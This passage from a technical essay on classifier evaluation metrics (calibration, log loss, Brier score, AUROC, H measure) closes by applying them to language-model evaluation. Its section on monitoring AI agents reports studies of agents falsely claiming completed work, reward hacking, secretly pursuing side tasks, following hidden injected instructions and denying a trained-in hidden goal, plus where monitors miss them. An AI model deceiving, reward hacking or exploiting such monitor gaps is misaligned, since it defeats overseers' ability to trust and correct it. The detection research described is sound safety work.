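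The same problem affects *reliability diagrams*, which plot the observed share of positives in each bin against the predicted probability. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew them for 86 daily rain forecasts at Niamey in Niger and found that the diagrams for one forecasting method looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. They propose choosing the bins by isotonic regression, so that the analyst doesn't have to choose them. The diagram then shows where the probabilities are too high or too low, which can't be seen from any single number.

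In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note that ECE isn't a proper scoring rule and that the field has no agreed way to measure degrees of miscalibration. Ferrer and Ramos go further and argue that no calibration metric should help decide which model is better, because a proper scoring rule already measures both calibration and discrimination.

Ferrer and Ramos recommend *calibration loss*, the amount by which recalibration lowers a proper score, to developers who want to know whether a model needs repair. Researchers in speaker verification, which confirms a person's identity by voice, introduced a version in 2006. The overconfident model's calibration loss under log loss is the 0.0513 in the formula. Unlike ECE, calibration loss is in the same unit as the model's other gains and losses.

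### Reporting log loss before and after recalibration

One compromise is to report log loss both before and after recalibration. The overconfident model would get 0.1220 before and 0.0707 after, and the calibrated model would get 0.0707 both times. Readers could see that the two models' predictions are equally informative and that the overconfident model needs recalibration.

Berta and colleagues argue for using the loss after recalibration to choose between versions of a model. They tracked an image classifier during training and found that its miscalibration and its loss after recalibration were lowest at different points. Stopping when the ordinary log loss was lowest minimized neither. Stopping when the loss after temperature scaling was lowest, and then recalibrating, gave a lower final loss on a variety of tasks. Log loss before recalibration is therefore the wrong criterion for a developer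 who will recalibrate anyway.

Log loss after recalibration depends on the method used. With temperature scaling, the overconfident model would score 0.0946 instead of 0.0707 and look much worse than the calibrated model, even though the two rank cases identically. When the base rate in use is far from the one implied by a model's scores, recalibration should include an intercept, as Platt scaling does.

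Which cases the evaluator uses matters even more. In their decompositions, Dimitriadis and colleagues fit isotonic regression to the same outcomes they then use to score it, which makes every recalibration look better than it would be in practice. Their rain forecasts give a rough idea of how much better. It rained on roughly half the days, and the constant model's Brier score was 0.244.

| Rain forecast for Niamey | Brier score | After isotonic regression |
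|---|---|---|
| European ensemble forecast | 0.266 | 0.200 |
| Ensemble with a statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.214 |
| Reference forecast from past climate | 0.234 | 0.212 |
| Purely statistical forecast | 0.206 | 0.189 |

The ensemble, which combines 52 runs of a leading weather model, moves from last place to second, but that repair was made with hindsight. The second row shows a correction of the same ensemble that forecasters could apply before knowing the weather. It reached only 0.232, about half of the improvement. The comparison is loose because the correction reworks the ensemble's raw output rather than only rescaling its probabilities. Still, it is a reason not to treat the last column as a score that users could get.

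An evaluator can avoid hindsight by *cross-fitting*, which means splitting the test set in two, fitting the repair on each half and scoring it on the other. With 20 positives, each repair would be fitted to only 10 and, judging by Ebrahim's results, could easily make a good model look worse. That penalty is fair if users will have equally few positives. If they will have more, the evaluator should find more labelled cases for the repair, and use the same cases and method for every model.

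Reporting both numbers still leaves open which one should be the headline. Ferrer and Ramos treat a model with a recalibration step as a new system, to be scored like any other. By that logic, the headline should be the log loss of the probabilities users will receive, measured after recalibration if the product includes that step and before if it doesn't. This doesn't disadvantage a developer who believes recalibration is easy, since they can do it before the comparison.

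Someone who prefers to ignore miscalibration can measure discrimination with resolution instead of AUROC, as Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest. The two metrics can disagree. The broad model has a higher AUROC than the calibrated model but a lower resolution (0.025 against 0.027). The calibrated model's small group with a 30% risk counts more toward resolution, while the broad model's 700 low-scoring cases, none of them positive, count more toward AUROC.

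## Which error costs each metric assumes

The broad model has the higher AUROC and the calibrated model has the higher resolution. Which is better for a hospital depends on the cost of a missed positive relative to a false alarm. Accuracy, the Brier score, log loss and AUROC can all be written as decision costs added up over a range of these cost ratios, but they weight the ratios differently.

### Costs at each threshold

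As before, a false positive costs $c$ and a false negative costs $1-c$, so a user who treats the predicted probabilities as correct flags every case with a probability of at least $c$. The table gives the total cost per 1,000 cases at three cost ratios.

| Cost ratio $c$ | Harm of a missed positive, in false alarms | Constant | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 199 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
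| 0.1 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 18 |

At a threshold of 0.005, the constant and calibrated models flag everyone, and for each model the 980 false alarms cost 4.9. The overconfident model gives 960 cases a probability of 0.001, so the user doesn't flag them and misses 8 positives. At a threshold of 0.1, the constant model flags nobody and misses all 20 positives.

Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 counts only the bottom row, and net benefit counts only the one row the evaluator picks. The calibrated and overconfident models have log losses of 0.0707 and 0.1220, but as the decision curves showed, they lead to the same decisions for every $c$ between 0.0083 and 0.30, so a hospital whose $c$ is in that range has no reason to prefer either one.

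### Log loss and the Brier score as sums of costs

Suppose an evaluator gives each cost ratio a weight $w(c)$. A user misses a positive with predicted probability $p$ whenever $c$ is above $p$, and each miss costs $1-c$. The user wrongly flags a negative whenever $c$ is at or below $p$, at a cost of $c$. The weighted costs for the two kinds of case are

$$\text{positive: } \int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad \text{negative: } \int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc$$

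If the weight is $1/(c(1-c))$, these become

$$\int_p^1 \frac{dc}{c} = -\ln p, \qquad \int_0^p \frac{dc}{1-c} = -\ln(1-p)$$

This is the log loss on one case. If every cost ratio has a weight of 1, the integrals are $(1-p)^2/2$ and $p^2/2$, which are half the Brier score.

Flores and colleagues trace both results to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, and credit Schervish (1989) with interpreting them as a mixture of yes-or-no decisions. They equate the Brier score with the average cost in their main text, but their cost table and appendix proof give an average cost of half the Brier score.

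Log loss is much more sensitive than the Brier score to small predicted probabilities because it weights the cost ratios differently. The Brier score gives cost ratios between 0.01 and 0.1 ten times as much weight as those between 0.001 and 0.01. Log loss gives the two ranges nearly equal weight, because it spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of $c$. Its weight also grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. If a positive has a predicted probability of zero, a user misses it at every cost ratio, even when a miss is a billion times as bad as a false alarm, so the log loss is infinite.

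Equal weighting depends on the unit of cost, so it isn't neutral. Here the unit is the combined cost of one false positive and one missed positive. If the unit were the cost of one missed positive alone, the same Brier score would come from a weight proportional to $1-c$, and the same log loss from a weight of $1/c$.

The overconfident model's total log loss is about 51 higher than the calibrated model's, and the integrals also show which cost ratios account for the gap. Cost ratios between 0.30 and 0.90, where the overconfident model flags 40 cases that the calibrated model does not, contribute 41.3. Those between 0.001 and 0.0083, where it fails to flag the other 960 cases, contribute 9.9. The range in between contributes nothing. The lower range accounts for 19% of the gap in log loss but less than 1% of the gap in Brier score.

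### Hand's objection to AUROC

AUROC can also be written as an average cost, but with weights that depend on the model. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed this by assuming that users always choose the threshold with the lowest cost for their cost ratio. For a given $c$, that threshold is the score at which the true share of positives is $c$. Each score therefore corresponds to one cost ratio. If one weights each cost ratio by the share of cases that have the corresponding score, the average cost is

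$$\bar{C} = 2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. To see why, consider the cases at one score. Multiplying their number by $c$ gives the number of positives among them, and multiplying it by $1-c$ gives the number of negatives. The false-positive part of the cost then counts the pairs in which a negative outscores a positive. The false-negative part counts the same pairs again, which produces the factor of 2.

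The formula holds exactly for the invented models:

| | Cost ratios averaged, with their weights | Average cost per 1,000 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.02 (100%) | 19.6 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated | 0.0083 (96%) and 0.30 (4%) | 8.4 | 0.786 |
| Broad | 0 (70%) and 0.067 (30%) | 5.6 | 0.857 |

The broad model has the lowest average cost partly because 70% of its weight is on a cost ratio of zero, where false alarms have no cost and so flagging everyone has none either. The calibrated model has no weight there. At the same cost ratio, the broad model has the lower cost only when $c$ is below 0.031. The calibrated model has the lower cost from there up to 0.30, and above 0.30 both flag nobody.

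Hand calls AUROC incoherent because the error costs it assumes depend on the classifier being evaluated. How bad it is to miss a tumour depends on the disease and the treatment, and can't depend on which classifier was used. Hand compares using AUROC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers without their units. In one of Hand's constructed examples, two classifiers both have an AUROC of 0.75, but AUROC puts about 70% of the weight on equal error costs for one and none for the other.

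The cost ratios average to the base rate for every model, which is 0.02 in all three rows of the table, and only their spread around it differs between models. But Flores and colleagues see no principled reason to treat the base rate as an estimate of the true cost ratio.

### The H measure

Hand's alternative, the *H measure*, uses one distribution of cost ratios for every model. The original default is a beta distribution with density $6c(1-c)$, known as Beta(2,2), which peaks at equal costs. If $L$ is a model's average cost under this distribution and $L_{\max}$ is that of a model whose scores carry no information, then

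$$H = 1 - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

A perfect model has an H of 1, and the constant model has an H of 0. Like AUROC, H doesn't detect miscalibration, because it assumes that users find the best threshold whatever the model's scores are. The calibrated and overconfident models therefore have the same H.

Hand also compared two logistic regressions that predicted whether bank customers would be good or bad risks. One used personal details such as age and number of children, and the other used financial details such as mortgage payments. The financial model had the higher AUROC (0.591 against 0.567) but the lower H (0.035 against 0.038). The two measures can therefore disagree on real data, but this example gives little reason to prefer either model, because both were poor and their H values were very close.

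A distribution centred on equal costs is a bad fit for rare positives. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, reported hearing from users with base rates of 2.4% and 0.032%. In card fraud, their example of unequal costs, a false alarm may require one phone call, while a missed fraud may cost thousands of dollars. Their new default distribution for the H measure is Beta($1+\pi$, $2-\pi$), which peaks at a cost ratio equal to the base rate $\pi$.

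| | AUROC | H, original default | H, new default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated | 0.786 | 0.091 | 0.22 |
| Broad | 0.857 | 0.008 | 0.067 |

Both versions of H rank the calibrated model first. The new default still fits rare positives only loosely. At a base rate of 2%, it peaks at a cost ratio of 0.02 but puts half its weight above 0.30. The paper says that the new default reduces to the original when the classes are balanced, but the formula then gives Beta(1.5,1.5).

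Hand concedes that any default distribution of costs is arbitrary. He advises researchers who know something about the costs to choose a distribution that reflects them and to report the result under the default as well. The default, though arbitrary, is at least the same for every model in a comparison.

### Thresholds that ignore the costs

In reply, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accepted Hand's algebra but rejected the assumption that users find the best threshold. Users may never look at a ROC curve, and the best threshold on one dataset may be a poor one on the next. Flach and colleagues instead draw the cost ratio evenly from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, whatever the cost ratio. In the units used here, the average cost is

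$$\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \frac{\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2}{4}$$

The second term is the same for every model, so a higher AUROC always means a lower average cost. The cost ratios also no longer depend on the model, which answers the objection that AUROC is incoherent.

Setting the threshold at a random case's score is very wasteful when positives are rare, because it flags about half of all cases on average. The calibrated model's average cost would be 244 per 1,000, of which 240 comes from the second term. Flagging nobody would cost only 10 per 1,000 under the same spread of cost ratios.

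*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) describes a more sensible rule that also leads to AUROC. The user flags a share $1-c$ of cases, which is larger when missed positives are more costly. The calibrated model's cost would then be 161 per 1,000, still far more than the cost of flagging nobody, because the share flagged doesn't depend on how rare positives are.

Their comparison of a naive Bayes model with a decision tree shows how much the rule matters. Naive Bayes had the better AUROC (0.79 against 0.67), and the tree had the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33). The expected losses in the table are all averaged over the same uniform distribution of cost ratios, on a scale twice that used here.

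| How users set the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cost ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To flag a share of cases set by the cost ratio | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The tree is better for users who trust the scores as probabilities, while naive Bayes is better for users who only rank cases by them. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the error costs and how users will set their thresholds.

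Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, restated the objection without mentioning costs. AUROC is also a linear function of the share of correct decisions, averaged over probability thresholds, and the distribution of those thresholds again differs between models. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUROC is coherent when users will act on a fixed share of cases, for example because of a budget, but say its assumption about which shares are likely is rarely, if ever, appropriate.

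Hand's result means that a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a lower average cost for users who choose the best threshold for their own costs. Flach and colleagues show that AUROC has a consistent cost interpretation, but users who behaved as it assumes would do badly at finding rare positives. The dispute doesn't affect AUROC's meaning as the chance that a positive outscores a negative, which Flach and colleagues call "undoubtedly model-independent and therefore coherent". The dispute also doesn't matter when one ROC curve is above another everywhere, because the higher curve's cost is then at least as low at every cost ratio.

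### Thresholds that nobody would use

Hand's objection doesn't apply to log loss, which uses the same weights for every model. But those weights may not match anyone's costs. The overconfident model's log loss is 51 points higher than the calibrated model's, and 38 of those points come from cost ratios above 0.5. At those ratios a false alarm is worse than a missed positive, which is seldom true for people searching for something rare.

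*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives examples in which a proper score ranks medical tests in an order that doctors would reject. In one, 20% of cancer patients have cancer in nearby lymph nodes. Missing it leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes is fairly harmless, so a doctor might operate when the risk of cancer in the nodes is 5%. The table compares two yes-or-no tests and two prediction models that rank patients identically. The tests' Brier scores use the share of patients with each result who have the disease as the predicted risk for that result.

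| | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 50% recall and a 5% false positive rate | 0.117 | 0.098 |
| Test with 95% recall and a 50% false positive rate | 0.139 | 0.169 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 |

In both pairs, the Brier score is better for the option that misses more cancers. Assel and colleagues didn't test log loss, but it ranks both pairs the same way. The log losses of the two tests are 0.39 and 0.42, and the model that underestimates risk has a log loss about 0.02 lower than the other's. At a base rate of 20%, the extra weight that log loss gives to low thresholds isn't enough to reverse either ranking.

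Assel and colleagues say they don't object to the Brier score in general and use it themselves in the early stages of building a model. They object to using it to decide which test or model doctors should adopt. Hoessly (2026) makes a similar distinction in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. The Brier score measures how close predictions are to the true risks, and researchers can assess clinical impact separately, for example with net benefit.

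One of Hoessly's examples shows why some weight on very low thresholds is useful. A patient has a true risk of 10%, and one model predicts zero while another predicts 25%. Zero gets the better expected Brier score, 0.100 against 0.1125, although a doctor might well prefer 25%. Predicting zero leads to wrong decisions at thresholds below 10%, and predicting 25% does so at thresholds between 10% and 25%. The Brier score penalises the wider range more. Log loss gives 25% a much better score than zero, because so much of its weight is close to zero.

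### Scores for a limited range of thresholds

Flores and colleagues respond to Assel and colleagues by averaging only over plausible cost ratios, from a lower bound $a$ to an upper bound $b$. The evaluator moves any prediction below $a$ up to $a$ and any above $b$ down to $b$. The outcomes get the same treatment, so that 0 becomes $a$ and 1 becomes $b$. If $\tilde p$ and $\tilde y$ are the adjusted predictions and outcomes, the average cost is

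$$\frac{\text{Brier}(\tilde p) - \text{Brier}(\tilde y)}{2(b-a)}$$

if the weight is even over $c$, and

$$\frac{\text{log loss}(\tilde p) - \text{log loss}(\tilde y)}{\ln\frac{b}{1-b} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

if it is even over the log-odds of $c$. Both scores compare the adjusted values with the original outcomes. These formulas follow from the cost table. The versions printed in the paper leave out the 2 in the Brier formula and reverse the sign of the log-loss formula.

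Suppose the plausible thresholds for the invented test set run from 5% to 20%. The calibrated and overconfident models then have the same adjusted predictions, 0.20 for the high group and 0.05 for the low group. Each model's squared errors total 18.40, and those of the adjusted outcomes total 15.25. Dividing the difference of 3.15 by 0.30 gives each model an average cost of 10.5 per 1,000 cases. The broad model has a high AUROC, but its average cost is 17.2, hardly better than the constant model's 17.5.

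The same range gives 59 per 1,000 for the lymph node test with 95% recall and 93 for the one with 50% recall, the order Assel and colleagues wanted. Flores and colleagues repeated the full simulation with a million cases and found that the bounded Brier score ranked the options much as net benefit at 5% did. However, their prediction models don't seem to match the originals. The model labelled well calibrated has a worse Brier score (0.17) than the one that underestimates risk (0.15), which should be impossible in so large a sample when the models rank patients identically. The results for the two tests don't have this problem.

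Like clipped log loss, bounded scores are proper but not strictly proper. A model chosen by a bounded score may be badly wrong outside the bounds, so they need to include the decision threshold of everyone who will use the model. Flores and colleagues suggest setting the lower bound where the harms of treatment would outweigh any realistic benefit, and the upper bound where no patient would demand more certainty before acting. They think doctors can supply these two limits more easily than the spread of a beta distribution.

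### The breast cancer study

Flores and colleagues' study of breast cancer risk shows how much the range can matter. Doctors offer tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer in women whose risk is high enough, but they disagree about the threshold. An older standard is 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%, and other work often uses 2%. The researchers compared the models described earlier with a version of XGBoost they had modified to use an internal decision threshold of 2%.

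| | Logistic regression with breast density | XGBoost | XGBoost modified for 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Bounded log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified model has by far the worst log loss, but its bounded log loss is about 20% lower than that of the others, and its bounded Brier score is also the best. Flores and colleagues report that moderate changes to the bounds don't affect the ranking. A clinic that chose by ordinary log loss would have rejected the model that does best at the thresholds doctors debate.

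Poor calibration may explain part of this result. A calibrated model with a Brier score of 0.0263 can't have a log loss above about 0.124, so neither of the standard models was well calibrated on these data. Perfect recalibration would have cut their log loss by about a fifth or more, and it might also have improved their decisions between 1.66% and 3%. The study is good evidence that choosing a model by ordinary log loss can lead to the wrong choice when the models are used without recalibration. It doesn't show whether the modified model would still have done better if the developers had recalibrated all of them.

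### When the base rate is uncertain too

A range of thresholds that is plausible at one hospital may be too narrow for a model used at many. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, by Flores and colleagues, instead fixes the cost ratio and averages over a range of base rates, assuming that each hospital can use the odds formula to correct the probabilities for its own base rate. The average weights the log-odds of the base rate evenly, because a disease can be many times more common in one population than in another. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, this puts about half of the weight on base rates below 1 in 1,000.

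Changing the base rate has much the same effect as changing the threshold. Suppose every hospital acts when a patient's risk, corrected for the hospital's own base rate, is at least 10%, and the model comes from a population with a base rate of 2%. A hospital with a base rate of 20% would flag every case with an original probability of at least 0.9%. One with a base rate of 0.2% would flag only those with an original probability of at least 53%. The calibrated and overconfident models lead to the same decisions at the first hospital. At the second, the calibrated model flags nobody, while the overconfident model still flags its high group, in which only about 4% of cases would be positive.

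The paper applies this approach to predictions of death in intensive care, using a public dataset in which about 10% of patients died. AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but accuracy at equal base rates was consistently lower for them. The model separated African American patients' risks more sharply but was badly miscalibrated for them, while it had almost no miscalibration for white patients. African American patients made up only about 10% of the data, and the researchers say the sample is too small to generalise from.

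Averaging over both uncertain costs and uncertain base rates is possible, but it makes the formulas much harder to compute and interpret, so the paper recommends fixing the cost ratio and varying only the base rate.

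## Metric choice in language-model evaluation

People who evaluate language models choose between these metrics when they predict whether a model's answer is right, look for rare misbehaviour or score forecasts of future events. In the first task, the labels depend on the model as well as the question, because different models get different questions wrong. In tumour detection, by contrast, the labels are the same whichever classifier a hospital uses.

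### Predicting whether an answer is right

Someone who uses a language model's answers may want to know which ones to check. A classifier can score each answer by how likely it is to be wrong. The errors are then the positives, and the language model's error rate is the base rate.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, six times each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try, and the weakest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered 68.7% correctly. Out of 3,264 answers each, that is about 72 errors for Astra and 1,020 for Flash-Lite.

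The 72 errors are also less informative than 72 independent errors would be. Astra got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of the questions, hardly more than its single-try accuracy, so most of its errors come from about a dozen questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.08 for an AUROC of 0.80 based on a dozen independent positives.

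Two models' AUROCs would be hard to compare even if both models made many errors. Suppose a test has 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and each model's confidence on each kind of question equals its chance of being right on that kind.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right, easy questions | 95% | 98% |
| Chance of being right, hard questions | 25% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 81.0% | 97.4% |
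| AUROC for predicting errors | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Log loss | 0.271 | 0.118 |
| Log-loss skill | 0.44 | 0.02 |

The weaker and stronger models both predict their own chances of error perfectly, but AUROC makes the weaker one look much better at it, because most of its errors are on questions it correctly rates as hard. Log loss favours the stronger model, mainly because it makes few errors. A fair comparison of two ways to predict errors therefore uses the same model's answers for both.

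*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses a model's internal signals to predict when it will call a software tool incorrectly. The paper recommends AUROC for comparing models because class imbalance doesn't affect that metric. This is true if one model only makes more errors of the same kind, but not if the better model has stopped making the errors that were easiest to predict.

These metrics also depend on what counts as an error. Kelly and colleagues score refusals as failures, and refusals make up nearly a fifth of Claude Opus 5.5's failures but none of those by OpenAI's or Google's models. Refusals are easy to detect, so including them would raise the AUROC of almost any error detector for Opus. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. These percentages are the recall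 of hedging as a sign of failure. Kelly and colleagues didn't label hedging in correct answers, so its false positive rate is unknown.

### Measuring ranking and probability separately

*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) presents a method for estimating, partway through a maths problem, whether a model will reach the right answer. The method takes a signal from each stretch of reasoning, such as the model's confidence or a phrase in which it corrects itself. It learns from past problems how common each signal is in successful and unsuccessful attempts, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of success.

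They measured ranking by AUROC and probability quality by the Brier score. The table gives results for the version that uses only confidence scores and the best version that uses richer signals, such as wording or the model's internal states.

| Problem set | Error rate | Change in Brier score, confidence only | AUROC gap, confidence only | AUROC gap, best richer signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, hardest level | 71% | −0.156 | +0.017 | +0.110 |
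| RIMO-N | 47% | −0.163 | −0.043 | +0.054 |
| AIME 2025 | 52% | −0.182 | −0.107 | −0.004 |

On AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, the confidence-only version improved the Brier score but had the worst AUROC gap. The Brier change is relative to a moving average of the scores, while the AUROC gap is relative to the best of several baselines. Some of the contrast therefore comes from the Brier score being compared with an easier baseline.

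A result with another model, Qwen3-14B, is more convincing. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the confidence-only version beat a recalibrated baseline by 0.061 in Brier score (95% interval 0.002 to 0.123), but its AUROC was 0.024 below the best baseline's. Errors were common in all of Song and colleagues' tests, so the results are of little use for judging models that are right 97% of the time.

*STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler signal for multiple-choice questions. It cuts off a model's written reasoning after each line, adds "Final Answer:", and records the probability the model gives to its eventual answer. The estimate is the average of these probabilities, with more weight on later lines.

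The reported results use only ranking metrics, and the better method depends on which metric is used. With Qwen2.5-7B on the reading test Belebele, where about 10% of answers were wrong, STEP had an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.787 for a simpler method that checks only which answer leads after each line. The simpler method had the higher AUPRC for errors (0.498 against 0.465), so it may be better at ranking errors at the top of a review list.

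A proper score would help here because STEP's output looks like a probability. Yu and colleagues observe that by the last lines the model has near-total confidence in its answer, whether or not the answer is right. If a user read 0.99 as a probability, each wrong answer with that score would add 4.6 to the total log loss. The ranking metrics don't measure whether STEP's averages are similarly overconfident.

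Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, ask which answers to review when there is time for only a few. They compare a model's own judgement of its answers with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. They also prove a formula that links AUROC to review budgets:

$$\text{average recall over all budgets} = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

For the calibrated model in the invented example, this gives 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.786 = 0.78. At a budget of 5%, its recall is only 0.60.

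In all six of Gulati and Wunder's tests, the probe found more errors than the model's own judgement at a 5% budget, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. In one test, using Qwen2.5 on school maths problems, the difference in AUROC could have been due to chance, but the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. However, the probe needs labelled answers from the same task, and its AUROC fell whenever they moved it to another set of problems.

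They also tested rerunning the model on suspect answers instead of having a person check them. A score that predicts errors well can still be a poor guide to which answers to rerun, because the model gets some questions wrong however often it tries. The score should estimate the chance that a rerun will correct a wrong answer, minus the chance that it will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

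### Detecting rare misbehaviour

Developers use probes and language models as classifiers to monitor AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Since most of what an agent does is harmless, recent papers often report recall at a low false positive rate as well as AUROC.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to detect when an agent makes a false claim about its work, such as reporting that it deleted emails when it hadn't. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) compared a small trained classifier with a language-model judge for detecting *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its task is scored. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors for high-stakes requests, upcoming refusals, and agents about to obey instructions that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output.

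| Detector | AUROC | Intended false positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, false claims | 0.979 | 1% | 19% |
| same probe | 0.979 | 2% | 57% |
| same probe | 0.979 | 5% | 100% |
| Gao, high-stakes requests | 0.957 | 5% | 64% |
| Gao, refusals | 0.935 | 5% | 72% |
| Gao, hidden instructions | 0.922 | 5% | 0% |
| Belenky and colleagues, small classifier | 0.947 | 5% | 83% |
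| Belenky and colleagues, language-model judge | 0.951 | 5% | 71% |

The judge's AUROC is slightly higher than the small classifier's, but at the 5% limit the judge misses 29% of the hacks and the classifier misses 17%. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in detecting agents that secretly pursue a side task. Its best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that reads only the agent's actions. At a 1% false positive rate, one of its probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps by a large agent, Qwen3.5-397B, than a language-model monitor did.

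Another of their results shows that a probe with a moderate AUROC can detect almost nothing at a low false positive rate. They trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. For denials made to free users, with whom the model behaves normally, the probe's AUROC was 0.75, but its recall at a 2% false positive rate was only 2%, no better than flagging at random. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when talking to free users, in which case the denials aren't lies and the labels are wrong.

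#### False alarms per turn, per attempt and per task

The false positive rates in the table are not all measured over the same unit. Zhang and colleagues measure false alarms per turn of an agent's work, but recall per run. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs. Their figures also come from only 37 false claims, so the recall of 19% represents 7 cases.

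Gao's hidden-instruction test counts false alarms more strictly. The agent tries each task ten times, and the task counts as a false alarm if any harmless attempt triggers the monitor. If the ten attempts are harmless and independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of tasks requires a rate of about 0.5% per attempt. This partly explains how a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922, measured on individual attempts, could miss all 38 tasks that included a harmful attempt. Even so, thresholds that Gao set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 19% to 20% on the test tasks.

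Negatives can also be too scarce to set a threshold, although they are usually plentiful for rare-event detectors. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless tasks. The chance that more than 5% of new harmless tasks will exceed it is at most $0.95^m$, which drops below 5% only when $m$ reaches 59. If the developer can tolerate 10% of new harmless tasks exceeding the threshold, the same calculation requires 29 tasks. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless tasks, so Gao declined to set a threshold for a monitor with an AUROC of 0.874.

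A smaller problem is that coarse scores can keep a monitor from matching a target false positive rate exactly. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares monitors at a nominal 1% false positive rate. One of them, the language model Kimi K3, scores harmfulness in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so many cases tie. It flagged 23 of 3,846 harmless records (0.6%), while another monitor flagged 38 (1.0%). Comparing their recall would put Kimi K3 at a slight disadvantage because its actual false positive rate was lower.

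Pooling data from different sources can distort AUROC in language-model evaluation, as it can when the data come from different hospitals. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, therefore also reports AUROC calculated separately for each source and then averaged.

#### What log loss could add

Most of these detectors don't produce probabilities. The probes in the cyber-misuse study output unbounded scores, for which log loss isn't defined. Dividing Kimi K3's scores by 100 would produce numbers between 0 and 1, but their log loss would mostly measure how well that arbitrary conversion happened to match the observed frequencies.

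Probes that produce probabilities are often trained on balanced data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of true and false statements. If only one case in 1,000 is positive in practice, the odds formula turns such a probe's probability of 0.90 into about 0.009. The raw probabilities could therefore have a very high log loss in practice even if their log loss on a balanced test set is very low.

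With recalibrated probabilities, a reviewer could see how likely an alarm is to be real, which recall at a fixed false positive rate doesn't show. A team could then compare alarms from different monitors. But recalibration needs labelled positives, and 37 false claims are few to divide between fitting and testing. It also needs a realistic base rate. Zhang and colleagues deliberately put agents under pressure in their tests, and the share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0% to 25% depending on the model. None of these figures is a reliable estimate for ordinary use.

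Recalibration can credit a detector with information that came only from the labels. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) asked a language model which answers came from a copy of itself that had secret instructions to wish the user harm. The model's AUROC was 0.36, so it tended to pick the wrong answers. Platt scaling could fit a negative slope, which would reverse the ranking and raise the AUROC to 0.64, but only by using the correct labels. Amram therefore left the scores unchanged. For detectors that users will apply without labels, AUROC and recall on the original scores are fairer metrics to report.

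### Forecasting future events

Forecasting benchmarks collect probabilities, so they can use proper scores directly, usually the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, calls it standard in research on language-model forecasting. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) chooses it because yes-or-no predictions hide a forecaster's confidence, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses it because it is proper. Both reasons explain why the field rejects accuracy, but they apply equally to log loss and so don't explain the preference for the Brier score.

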